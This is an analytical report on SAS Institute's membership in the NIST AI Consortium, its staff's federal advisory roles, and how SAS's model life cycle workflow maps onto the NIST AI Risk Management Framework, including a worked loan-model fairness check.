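# SAS Institute, the NIST AI Consortium and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

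## What are SAS, the NIST framework and the NIST consortium?

SAS Institute is an American company that sells software for statistics, data management and artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The consortium aims to improve the measurement of AI systems. SAS has also published a sequence of tasks for modelling teams, based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from 2023. A company can use the framework without contacting NIST, and membership of the consortium does not show that a company follows the framework.

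SAS grew out of a statistics project at North Carolina State University and became a company in 1976. Customers use its main platform today, SAS Viya, to prepare data, build models and monitor them in use. Many customers work in regulated industries. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent, and insurers use them to set prices and sort claims. Regulators can ask these customers to explain a decision or show that a model does not discriminate. SAS has a unit for such questions, the Data Ethics Practice, led by Reggie Townsend. It handles responsible AI inside the company and with customers.

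### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to develop the framework as a voluntary guide, working with the private and public sectors, according to NIST's FAQ. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after a request for information, several public drafts and workshops. The framework is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as one that works reliably and safely, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy, treats people fairly, and allows people to understand its output and find out who is accountable for it.

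The working part of the document is its Core, which has four functions:

- **Govern** covers the whole organisation: its policies, its lines of responsibility, its training and its tolerance for risk.
- **Map** establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users and the people it could harm.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking the risks that the mapping turned up.
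- **Manage** covers the response to those risks.

Each function has numbered categories, and each category has numbered subcategories. For example, Map 1 is a category about understanding context, and Map 1.1 is its first subcategory. Govern has 19 subcategories and Map has 18. Nearly all of them describe an outcome and leave the organisation to work out how to reach it.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that actions "do not constitute a checklist, nor are they necessarily an ordered set of steps". NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, start on Map, then move to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier functions as they learn more. But users may take the functions in another order, and an organisation with few resources may pick only some subcategories. SAS itself chose the order of the tasks and what to include when it turned the framework into a fixed series of tasks.

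The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests ways to put the framework into practice. Its entry for each subcategory contains a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the documentation, and further reading. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

Map 1.1 shows how the framework and the Playbook fit together. Its outcome is that an organisation has understood and documented what a system is for, what good it might do, which laws, norms and expectations apply, and where it will run. NIST also lists considerations: the types of users and what they expect, the possible effects on anything from individuals to "the planet", the assumptions behind the system and their limits, and the metrics for testing it. The Playbook entry, in NIST's *Map*, suggests thirteen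 actions, including finding out whether an alternative without AI, or without any technology, would lead to a more trustworthy result.

Suppose an insurer wants a model that flags suspicious claims. Under Map 1.1, it would write down the model's purpose, the staff who will use it, the insurance law that applies, and what happens to an honest customer whose claim is flagged. It would also consider whether manually reviewing some claims would work well enough, as NIST suggests. Another suggestion is to trace how a change in the model affects later decisions. NIST gives the example of hiring, where changing what a model optimises can change how many candidates get an interview. The documentation questions include who will maintain, re-verify and monitor the system after launch. By the end of the Map function, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

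The framework sets no threshold for completing Map 1.1, so one insurer could report having done it after writing a two-page memo and another after months of interviews. NIST does not certify that companies or products conform to the AI RMF. The closest thing to an outside check in the Core is Measure 1.3, under which independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. The organisation chooses these people itself. A company that claims alignment with the framework is therefore describing its own work, and the value of the claim depends on the evidence the company offers.

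Version 1.0 of the framework is still current in late 2026, though NIST has added to it and the White House has ordered changes. NIST released the main addition, the Generative AI Profile, on July 26, 2024. A profile applies the framework to one technology or setting. This one describes the risks particular to systems that generate text, images and other content, and actions to manage them. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

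The ordered changes come from the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. As NIST summarises it, the plan included an instruction to revise the AI RMF and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the 2023 text, the instruction applies most clearly to Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and to Map 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, may also change. Fairness and bias, covered by Measure 2.11, are not on the White House's list, although NIST could still reword that subcategory.

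More than a year later, NIST has not published the revision. Its website describes the new version as in progress, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the framework. Products that companies built on the AI RMF in 2024 or 2025 are therefore still based on the current version, but the companies will have to check them against the framework again when NIST publishes the revision.

### The consortium

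Organisations that use the framework are meant to measure risks for which good measurements often do not exist. NIST acknowledged this when it set up the consortium. In its official notice of November 2, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST presented the AI RMF as a foundation for assessing risk, but added that using it would require better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems, which the consortium was to help develop. The consortium was also part of the response to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, and a core element of the new US AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced one day before the notice.

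Organisations applied with a letter that set out the role they wanted, their expertise and the products or data they would use. NIST (2023) asked for letters by December 2, 2023, and chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Membership was open to any organisation with something relevant to contribute, so it is weak evidence of good AI practices. On February 8, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the launch of the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), with more than 200 members. NIST placed it under the AI Safety Institute.

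Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. An organisation that cannot legally sign one may join under a separate agreement. The 2023 notice lists what NIST expected members to contribute: expertise in fields from AI measurement to economic analysis; models, data or products; infrastructure for shared projects; and space for workshops and visiting researchers. The list does not include adopting the AI RMF in their own business. Members agree to work with NIST staff and with one another, but NIST does not guarantee that it will use what they offer.

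Members also have administrative duties. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026), a member's agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally. The current agreement also limits what members may say publicly about the consortium.

During 2024 the members worked in five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), and model safety and security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* dates their first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland, to December 7, 2024. By then the consortium had more than 290 members. The presentation most directly linked to the AI RMF covered a voluntary template for reporting on risk management under the Generative AI Profile. Other presentations covered work on how to test whether models could assist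 chemical or biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards against the misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

NIST had closed the consortium to new members by then and expected to take applications again in 2025, but the next public call came in May 2026. In June 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the parent institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium had no new official name yet, though NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a fact sheet from the same month, calls it an "AI R&D consortium".

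That changed on May 29, 2026. NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and widened its scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. The change carried out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, as the news site FedScoop explained in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Six task groups replaced the five earlier areas:

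- **AI TEVV Zero Draft** prepares early drafts of standards for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which then go to the private-sector bodies that write standards.
- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** supports a tool kit for NIST's ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them by priority.
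- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- **AI Documentation Cards** produces standard templates for documenting datasets, models, whole systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** restarts a group from the earlier consortium.

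Some of the old agenda survives in this list. Misinformation, which the White House wants out of the AI RMF, is part of the BENGAL group's work. The change of direction is easier to see in the expertise that NIST requests from members. The 2023 notice had seventeen fields. The joining page that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has eleven, and the missing ones include AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming and fairness. Security vulnerabilities are new. In 2023 NIST also wanted models and products that would help to make AI safe and trustworthy "through the AI risk management framework"; the corresponding line now concerns the development of AI systems and has no reference to the framework. (The new page has "super intelligence" wherever one would expect "artificial intelligence". This is the administration's term for AI in general, and NIST (2026) also used it in a November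 bulletin on attacks against machine learning.)

Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST announced that they must sign an amendment to their agreements. In that day's Federal Register notice, however, NIST (2026) wrote only that members "may be asked to sign". By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. NIST also described the research as "ongoing" in the Federal Register notice, but in July it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that little had been happening.

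There is little evidence of what the consortium has done since August. The clearest change is in its membership. NIST counted more than 280 organisations in May, but the list it updated on October 20, 2026 has about 190 entries, including SAS Institute. NIST gives no reason for the drop. The obvious explanation would be that some members never signed the amendment, though mergers and closures could account for some of it.

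NIST has also released drafts on subjects close to those of the task groups. In July 2026 it published guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation and took comments until September 16. In August it released a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own AI evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, describes this method. The first draft predates the planned restart and the second was out by August 10, so neither is good evidence that the new task groups are producing results.

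Outsiders have had trouble following the consortium from the start. When it reappeared in May, FedScoop reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That slightly overstates the case, since there is a public account of the 2024 plenary, though it mostly lists topics. NIST promises work that is "open and transparent", but it undertakes to give the complete list of current activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members.

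## What has SAS done and said in federal AI standards work?

SAS joined the consortium when NIST launched it in February 2024. By then Reggie Townsend, the head of SAS's Data Ethics Practice, had spent almost two years on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. Both facts appear on NIST's website. There is much less evidence of what SAS contributed, and most of it comes from SAS's press releases and Townsend's interviews and articles.

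### The announcement

SAS announced in its press release that it was joining an effort to support safe and trustworthy AI. Townsend said SAS understood "the promises and risks of AI" and was committed to developing and promoting trustworthy systems. He expected the consortium to provide "a crucial service".

Much of the release is not SAS's own writing. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that offers its members AI assessments and certifications, joined at the same time, and its release has almost the same headline, subtitle and opening paragraph. It also has the same long quotation from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the same description of the consortium's members. The shared passages make up more than half of SAS's text, not counting the standard company description at the end. The Commerce Department or NIST probably sent members a template, which would be normal for a joint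 launch, so most of the release doesn't show what SAS itself thinks about AI standards.

Apart from Townsend's quotation, SAS added three paragraphs about itself. It said it had used AI in its software for decades and had set up the Data Ethics Practice because AI was spreading so fast. The unit's data scientists and business development specialists work with the people building SAS's technology. SAS also listed features of its Viya platform, including bias detection, explanations of model output and monitoring of models in use.

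SAS did not say which tasks, working groups or deliverables it would contribute to in the consortium, or which employees would take part. Its letter of application had to set out its intended role, but SAS has not published that letter.

The release does not mention the AI RMF either. This is a little surprising, since the consortium was to put the framework into practice, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). SAS may have planned to help with that, but it did not say so.

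According to the same FAQs, NIST had received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024. Its first list of members has 225 entries. Membership was less selective than these figures could make it look, because NIST chose among complete letters by order of arrival, and some of the 600 may have come after the deadline. SAS's place on the first list suggests that it applied promptly with a complete letter, but is not evidence that NIST rated it above the organisations left out.

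### SAS on the member lists

SAS Institute is on the inaugural member list that NIST published in February 2024, and is not one of the five organisations labelled "Provisional Member". It is also on the page that NIST updated on October 20, 2026, so it has probably signed the amendment that NIST sent to existing members that year. However, NIST does not state that every organisation on the page has signed.

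About 130 of the 225 original entries, including SAS, are still on the 2026 page.

Alteryx, Databricks, Dataiku and DataRobot, which compete with SAS in selling software for preparing data or building models, were on the first list but are not on the later one. Other competitors, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, are on both lists, and Domino Data Lab, a competitor that sells a platform for data science teams, has joined since the first. The Responsible AI Institute is no longer on the list, nor is EqualAI, a non-profit concerned with bias in AI that has Townsend on its board.

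NIST gives no reasons for any of these changes, and its public lists name the members without recording what each contributes. SAS's continued presence therefore doesn't show that it takes federal standards work more seriously than Databricks or DataRobot does. A company might leave because it objects to the new agreement, because its lawyers are slow, or because the employee who looked after the membership has changed jobs, and a company that stays might do very little.

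### What members may say in public

Since 2026, members have been able to do little to fill this gap themselves. NIST explained in July 2026 that the amended agreement limits them to one public statement about the consortium. NIST supplies the wording, and the member adds its name. The statement describes the member as collaborating with NIST on a new science of measurement for AI. It also includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and "does not endorse any product or service used", and it cites two Federal Register notices.

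NIST tells members to make no further public statements and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if it learns of any. Members may repost consortium news on social media only if NIST was the original source. An organisation that wants to publish an opinion article or something similar must send NIST the draft, which NIST staff will review with the agency's public affairs office.

SAS's 2024 announcement would break this rule several times, since it praises the consortium and includes a paragraph promoting Viya. The announcement is still on SAS's website. NIST's guidance does not cover statements members made before they signed the amendment.

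The rule could plausibly explain any silence since the summer of 2026, but it doesn't explain 2024 and 2025 well unless the original agreement had a similar clause. There is no good evidence that it did. NIST's earlier FAQs don't mention publicity, and both SAS and the Responsible AI Institute published releases that went far beyond what the amendment allows. Those releases are only weak evidence against an earlier clause, since NIST may have approved them in advance. SAS may have been free to describe its work in general terms during those two years and chosen not to, or it may have had little to describe.

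The disclaimer has a practical use for SAS's customers. If a bank is choosing between two modelling platforms and only one vendor belongs to the consortium, the bank can infer from membership only that the vendor has an agreement with NIST. NIST has not examined whether the platform detects bias accurately or whether its documentation would satisfy a regulator. Membership also doesn't mean that NIST has checked the workflow SAS built on the AI RMF, even if SAS employees used ideas from consortium meetings in its design.

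### Townsend on the National AI Advisory Committee

Townsend's seat on NAIAC gave him a more direct way to influence federal policy. Congress called for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members on April 14, 2022. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, the committee would advise on American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the effects on the workforce, and how the government managed its national AI initiative, including the balance of activities and funding.

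Townsend was one of twelve members who worked for technology companies. The others came from firms including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and DataRobot, a SAS competitor. Most of the remaining members came from universities and non-profits. The chair was Miriam Vogel, the chief executive of EqualAI. When SAS announced Townsend's appointment, it mentioned that EqualAI had recently invited him to join its board.

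SAS also said the appointment was for three years, with a possible second term if the Commerce Secretary agreed. A single term would have ended in the spring of 2025. It is unclear whether Townsend served beyond that, or exactly when he left. He was still a member in April 2024, and an author's note from later that year still cites his appointment. His current SAS biography, *Reggie Townsend*, refers only to "national committees and boards" and doesn't name NAIAC. The omission is consistent with a departure in 2025, but the biography is undated, and neither SAS nor the government seems to have announced that he left.

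While Townsend was a member, NAIAC strongly supported the AI RMF. Its first report to President Biden, in 2023, recommended that the government encourage public bodies and private companies to adopt the framework. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the suggested methods included procurement policies and conditions on federal funding. NAIAC also wanted Congress to fund NIST's AI work and the government to promote the framework abroad.

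Under the procurement proposal, vendors would have had to follow the framework to win contracts from agencies that required it. They would also have needed a way to show that they followed it without a certificate from NIST. This would have created demand for tools and advice that help companies document their compliance, which SAS and several other companies with members on the committee were in a position to sell. That is a reason to read the recommendation with some care, though there is no evidence that commercial interest produced it, and members from universities and civil society supported the same report.

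In December 2023, NAIAC argued in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* that the new institute needed enough money to do its own research, with full-time researchers, computing resources and support staff. For comparison, it cited the £100 million that the United Kingdom had announced as an initial investment in its own institute. The committee also suggested work on areas including red-teaming, the authentication of AI-generated content, a framework for AI audits, and methods for adapting the AI RMF to different kinds of organisation.

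In the document, NAIAC also warned about the consortium, which NIST was then assembling. It called members' voluntary work valuable but did not want the institute to rely on members alone for sensitive or critical tasks. NAIAC reasoned that because much of the government's AI strategy depended on what the institute produced, a neutral federal agency should set the research agenda and carry out key parts of the research. SAS joined the consortium as a voluntary member two months later.

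NAIAC issued this recommendation collectively and credited no individual member. Townsend may have drafted some or none of it, and he may have disagreed with parts. It would be wrong to cite either document as SAS's position.

### Townsend's own statements

Townsend's interviews are a better guide to what he thinks, although they contain little about technical standards. The most detailed is in Weldon's *U.S. Seeks Expert Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for the Global Association of Risk Professionals and published two months after NAIAC's first meeting. Townsend said AI could be "a great equalizer" but could also make life harder for people who were already struggling. He wanted the government to start with the most vulnerable groups because he assumed that a system that works for them would work for everyone else. He thought people could measure and reduce the risk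 of discrimination but not eliminate it.

His example was mortgage lending. A model might treat a person's postcode as a sign of creditworthiness in an area where banks once refused to lend to Black residents. It would then turn down people who could repay, at scale and with no loan officer to notice. Asked about ethics in data management, Townsend listed software capabilities such as detecting bias, explaining models and protecting privacy. He said his unit worked with SAS's developers and consultants to provide these capabilities to customers. So even in an interview about a public role, he treated trustworthy AI largely as something a company could build into a product.

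By April 2024 Townsend's emphasis had moved to AI literacy. SiliconANGLE's *National AI Advisory Committee seeks to head off disruption* (2024) reports his joint interview with Vogel at SAS's conference. Townsend said the committee wanted to prevent AI from disrupting the country faster than the country could bear, and to give everyone a chance to understand the technology. He rejected the idea that AI was unregulated, pointing out that many existing laws applied to it. SAS sponsored the segment, although SiliconANGLE states that sponsors have no editorial control.

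Townsend referred directly to the framework in a 2024 commentary for Federal News Network, which covers the US government workforce. The White House had recently told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and he offered them ten priorities. For the priority on standards, he advised them to build on what already existed. His first example was the AI RMF, which he listed alongside privacy laws in California and Colorado and several European regulations. He did not distinguish NIST's voluntary guidance from legal obligations.

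Some of Townsend's other advice overlaps with the framework but doesn't cite it. He said the first step in managing risk is to catalogue an agency's models, and Govern 1.6 of the AI RMF concerns an inventory of AI systems. He also recommended regular audits, continuous monitoring, training for staff at every level and public reports on results. An agency could use the article as a list of topics, but it would need NIST's text to learn what any of them involves. SAS sells software to governments, so Townsend was addressing possible customers as well as fellow policymakers.

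All these statements predate the change of administration in January 2025, so they do not show what Townsend thinks of the White House's order to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, a subject close to the one he discussed with Weldon in 2022.

### Comments to NIST and the White House

Companies can also influence standards by commenting on drafts. NIST publishes the names of those who respond, and SAS is not on the lists for four major consultations. Two were about the AI RMF itself. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* covers the first request for information, and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* covers the August 2022 draft. The other two were about NIST's tasks under President Biden's executive order, in early 2024, and the draft Generative AI Profile, later that year.

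The table shows whether SAS and two software trade associations, BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), each responded in their own name.

| Consultation | Entries on NIST's list | SAS | BSA | SIIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information on the AI RMF, 2021 | 106 | No | Yes | No |
| Second draft of the AI RMF, 2022 | about 75 | No | Yes | No |
| Tasks under the executive order, early 2024 | about 240 | No | Yes | Yes |
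| Draft Generative AI Profile, mid-2024 | about 80 | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of SAS's competitors responded more often, with Microsoft commenting all four times and IBM and Google three times each. Much smaller organisations and private individuals also sent comments, so the effort was not a serious obstacle for a company of SAS's size.

SAS may have left commenting to a trade association. BSA (2024) calls itself the leading advocate for the global software industry, and its president, Victoria Espinel, sat on NAIAC with Townsend. SIIA (2024) has nearly 400 member companies and commented on the draft profile and on NIST's plan for international work on AI standards. It is unclear whether SAS belonged to either association at the time. Even if it did, an association's letter is a compromise among many companies, so it would be weak evidence of what SAS wanted.

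The four lists are not a complete record. NIST also took comments on the framework's first draft and held workshops where SAS employees could have spoken. An employee could also have submitted comments under their own name. The White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, and NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, published 10,068 submissions. SAS could be among those respondents. But there is no known filing in which SAS told NIST or the White House what the AI RMF should contain, so no document supports crediting the company with a part in writing it.

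## How does the SAS workflow turn the NIST framework into steps?

SAS's most detailed public work on the AI RMF is a workflow that sets out a sequence of tasks for modelling teams. SAS assigns each task to a role, such as data engineer, and links many of the tasks to a subcategory of the framework. It has published two versions of the workflow under nearly the same name.

The older version is the Trustworthy AI Life Cycle Workflow, which runs inside SAS Viya. Sophia Rowland, a SAS product manager, and two colleagues described it in January 2024 in SAS's *Embedding responsible AI best practices within the model lifecycle*, and SAS announced it that April. Because this version is software, it can send work back automatically. According to *Implementing Trustworthy AI Models by Generating Comprehensive Model Cards Using Model Managers*, by the analyst firm QKS Group, the workflow returns to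 risk identification if the model owner rejects the proposed actions.

The life cycle document is the newer version. SAS (2025) released version 1.0 as a set of GitHub pages on April 24, 2025. A team on any platform can copy the pages and type in its answers. The document began as a companion to the workflow, but SAS acknowledges that the steps in the two don't fully match. It didn't replace the Viya version, which SAS was still presenting in June 2025 in *Responsible AI* (2025).

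SAS has been inconsistent about how closely the workflow follows the NIST framework. At the launch, SAS called the workflow "mapped to" the AI RMF. A year later, SAS wrote that it had designed the workflow to "enforce" the framework, even though the framework is voluntary. The description of a SAS video, *Trustworthy AI Lifecycle Workflow*, accurately claims only that the workflow reflects "some of the standards and best practices" in the framework.

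### The promised NIST listing

In April 2024, SAS said the workflow would soon be available through NIST's AI Resource Center, a website with material on using the framework. There is no evidence that this happened. The workflow would most likely appear in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of documents that match parts of the AI RMF to another standard or guide. In June 2026, the list had twelve entries, including some from Microsoft and BSA but none from SAS. NIST doesn't mention SAS on the center's home page either. NIST may have put the workflow elsewhere on the site, or posted it and later removed it.

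The center does publish material about individual companies. For example, NIST's *Workday Success Story* describes how the business software company Workday based templates and operating procedures on the AI RMF. Like consortium membership, inclusion in the center is not an endorsement, according to NIST's *Use Cases*.

The rules for crosswalks may have been an obstacle. The other resource must be free to use, and the crosswalk must not advertise a product. Anyone could download the workflow, but it needs SAS Viya, a commercial product. The life cycle document would meet the free-use rule more easily. Neither SAS nor NIST has explained what happened.

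NIST does not endorse the crosswalks on that list, but its staff check that each one accurately reflects the AI RMF. A listing would therefore have been useful evidence that SAS's mapping is accurate. No comparable outside check of the mapping seems to exist.

### The roles and phases

The SAS workflow has eight phases: identify stakeholders, document the project, prepare and assess data, train and assess models, test models, deploy the model, monitor it, and review the project. Teams work through them in order but can return to an earlier phase if a result is poor.

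Phase 1 assigns six roles, which SAS's *Identify stakeholders* defines as follows:

- The **model owner** leads the project, approves the others' work, is accountable for ethics and makes the final decision about using the model.
- The **model developer** is the data scientist who builds the model.
- The **model engineer** deploys it.
- The **model risk owner** identifies, manages and documents its risks.
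- The **data engineer** compiles and prepares the data.
- The **domain expert** answers questions about the business.

One person may hold several of these roles.

Phase 2 contains most of the paperwork. Of the 23 steps in SAS's *Document project*, 18 are things to document and five are approvals by the model owner. Suppose a bank wants a model to decide which loan applications to approve. The model owner would write down the model's purpose, its users, how they can give feedback, and how well the bank's current method works. That last item is valuable because a new model should have to beat the current method, which may simply be loan officers reading applications.

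The bank's model risk owner would then describe the possible harms and legal risks, how much risk the bank accepts, and what would make it change or withdraw the model. The model engineer would document how data reaches the model and where the model runs. The data engineer would list the variables for testing bias, the period the data covers, its known limitations and any private variables. Finally, the developer or data engineer would set out the testing strategy, a threshold for the main performance metric, and the protected classes among the people affected.

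The January 2024 article explains SAS's reasoning about data, deployment and monitoring in the Viya version, though the later document may differ in detail. SAS advises teams to remove personal information the model doesn't need, compare the training data with the population the model will serve, and look for proxy variables, which reveal membership of a protected class even when the class is not in the data. SAS's example is the number of past pregnancies, which is closely related to a person's sex. SAS accepts that some models should keep protected characteristics, especially in health care, where symptoms can differ between groups.

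After deployment, the team monitors the model because its accuracy will fall as conditions change. The team can then retrain the model, choose another or retire the project. A recurring review checks whether the original assumptions still hold and removes systems that nobody uses.

### How well the steps match NIST's text

The table shows some of the matches SAS makes in phases 1 and 2.

| SAS step | What the team documents | Subcategory SAS cites | Subject of that subcategory |
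|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The model owner | Measure 2.8 | Transparency and accountability risks |
| 2.1.5 | How users will give feedback | Map 5.2 | Regular engagement and use of feedback |
| 2.2.2 | Risk tolerance and criteria for action | Map 3.2 | Potential costs of errors |
| 2.3.1 | How data enters and leaves the system | Map 1.1 and 1.2 | Context of use; the team's diversity and expertise |
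| 2.4.3 | Known limitations of the data | Map 2.3 | Scientific integrity and testing |
| 2.4.4 | Private variables | Measure 2.10 | Privacy risk |
| 2.5.4 | Protected classes and their expected proportions | Map 5.1 | Likelihood and size of impacts |

Some of the steps stay close to NIST's text. In step 2.4.4, the data engineer considers whether private data could expose people to harm or legal action, a question that appears almost word for word in NIST's *Measure*. Step 2.4.3 follows the Playbook's list of places where data problems arise, from collection to analysis. But SAS leaves out NIST's suggestion to document the methods used and the efforts to reduce the risks.

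Matching the model owner to Measure 2.8 is defensible but incomplete. Under that measure, NIST asks who is accountable for ethical considerations throughout the life cycle, and SAS defines the role in nearly the same words. But Govern 2.1 is the more natural place for roles and responsibilities, and SAS's January 2024 article cited Govern 2 for them. A team that looks up only Measure 2.8 could miss that NIST refers to Govern 2.1 as a source of separate testing teams, which can make decisions independently of the developers.

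SAS cites Map 3.2 for risk tolerance. The citation is valid, since Map 3.2 mentions risk tolerance in connection with the costs of errors, but Map 1.5 is specifically about setting it. In Map 1.5, NIST suggests defining a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system. SAS has the team document criteria for action but doesn't require such a limit.

The weakest match in the table is Map 1.2 for step 2.3.1, because the step is about describing data flows and Map 1.2 is about team diversity. SAS also misses obvious matches. Step 2.4.2, on the period the data covers, has no citation, although NIST has a question on the same subject under Map 2.3. Phase 4, on bias and explainability, cites no subcategories, although Measure 2.11 covers bias and Measure 2.9 covers explainability.

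Phases 1, 2 and 4 cite nine of the 18 Map subcategories and four from Measure, but none from Govern or Manage. The January 2024 article adds Govern 2 for roles and Manage 4.1 and 4.2 for the recurring review. It covers Manage 4.1 only partly. That subcategory includes appeals, overrides and incident response, of which appeals would matter most to a loan applicant whom the model wrongly rejects. SAS's advice is about reviewing projects and removing old systems.

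Leaving out most of Govern is reasonable for a tool that handles one project at a time. For example, NIST suggests whistleblower policies and tested incident response plans, which a company should set up once for all its models. But a bank could finish all eight phases with much of the framework still to do. The gap in Manage is partly a matter of labelling. Retraining or withdrawing a model is a way of managing risk, and both options are in the document, but without a citation to Manage.

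### A worked bias check

In step 4.3, the model developer first decides whether the model needs a bias evaluation. A loan model clearly does. The developer then compares its performance across groups, using metrics the team chooses. SAS's *Train and assess model* suggests five fairness metrics, including equal opportunity. A model satisfies equal opportunity when its true positive rate is the same for every group, as SAS's *5 key questions to ask when developing trustworthy AI models* (2024) explains. For a loan model:

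true positive rate = creditworthy applicants approved ÷ all creditworthy applicants

Suppose the bank tests its model on two groups, with these invented results:

| | Creditworthy applicants | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Group B | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The gap is 15 percentage points. If the model had approved creditworthy people in group B at the same rate as those in group A, it would have approved 80 of them, so 15 people were denied a loan they should have had. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 26 points. A real bank would also have to estimate who was creditworthy, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

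The choice of metric can hide the problem. Suppose the test also included 100 applicants in group A and 200 in group B who were not creditworthy, and the model correctly rejected 80 and 175 of them, respectively. It would then be right about 240 of 300 people in each group, or 80%. SAS also suggests equal accuracy as a metric, and a team that used only that one would report no gap.

The developer also compares the model's average predictions for each group. The results go to the model owner, who decides in step 4.3.4 whether the documentation and the differences between groups are satisfactory. If not, SAS offers six options. The bank can retrain the model with new data, which would make sense if group B was underrepresented in the old data. It can fine-tune the model with the existing data, update the documentation, end the project, or choose a new "champion", the model the team prefers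 for production. The owner can also proceed with the same model after writing a justification.

A team that chooses the option of a new champion moves to phase 5 before doing the explainability check at the end of phase 4. The same list of options appears after the explainability check, so SAS may have written one list for several approval steps.

SAS sets no maximum gap, so the bank's owner may approve the 15 points. Owners must give a reason for proceeding only if they call the gap unsatisfactory, which gives an owner with doubts an incentive to call it satisfactory.

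NIST doesn't set a number either, and probably no single number would suit every model. But under Measure 2.11, it suggests that organisations define acceptable differences and decide what to do when a model exceeds them. The bank could do this in step 2.2.2, where it documents its criteria for action. The model would fail if the bank had set a limit of 10 points, but pass if it had required group B's rate to be at least 80% of group A's, because 65 is 81% of 80. Since reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions, the bank should choose one before it sees the results. In step 4.3.4, SAS does not tell the owner to go back to those criteria.

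### Approvals and the written record

The document's main strength is that it leaves a record. Git, the system behind GitHub, stores each change with its author and date. An auditor could see whether the bank set its limit before or after the test, who approved the model, and what justification they gave. If a rejected applicant later complained, the bank couldn't easily claim it had never known about the gap.

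SAS recommends starting with a "fork", GitHub's term for a linked copy of a project. Forks of public projects are public, so a bank that followed this advice would publish its risk assessment. SAS also describes how to download the files and start a new project, which the bank could keep private.

According to SAS, the finished documentation can support the claim that an organisation did its due diligence. That is reasonable, since Git records what people wrote and when, but a team can fill in every field and still have an unfair model. Most approvals in phase 2 are about whether the documentation is complete, so the owner could approve an assessment that is complete but poor.

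The approvals also lack independence. In step 2.1.7, the model owner reviews their own documentation and, if something is missing, assigns the task back to themselves. The model owner also approves the risk owner's assessment of the project, though one would expect the risk owner to check the project leader. Neither the risk owner nor the domain expert has a task in phase 4. Because one person may hold several roles, the same employee could build a model, assess its risks and approve it.

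This falls short of two parts of the framework. In Measure 1.3, NIST calls for assessors who did not build the system. In Map 1.5, it calls for decisions on whether to proceed to be independent of people's financial or reputational interests, and a project leader usually has a reputation at stake. Some banks will already have a separate team that checks models. Others could fix much of the problem by making the risk owner responsible for the approval in step 4.3.4 and barring that person from other roles.

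### Generative models and agents

SAS based the document on the Playbook as it stood in October 2023, nine months before NIST released the Generative AI Profile. The steps suit models that predict a number or a category, such as a credit score or a fraud alert. Such models are still common among SAS's customers, so the document is still relevant.

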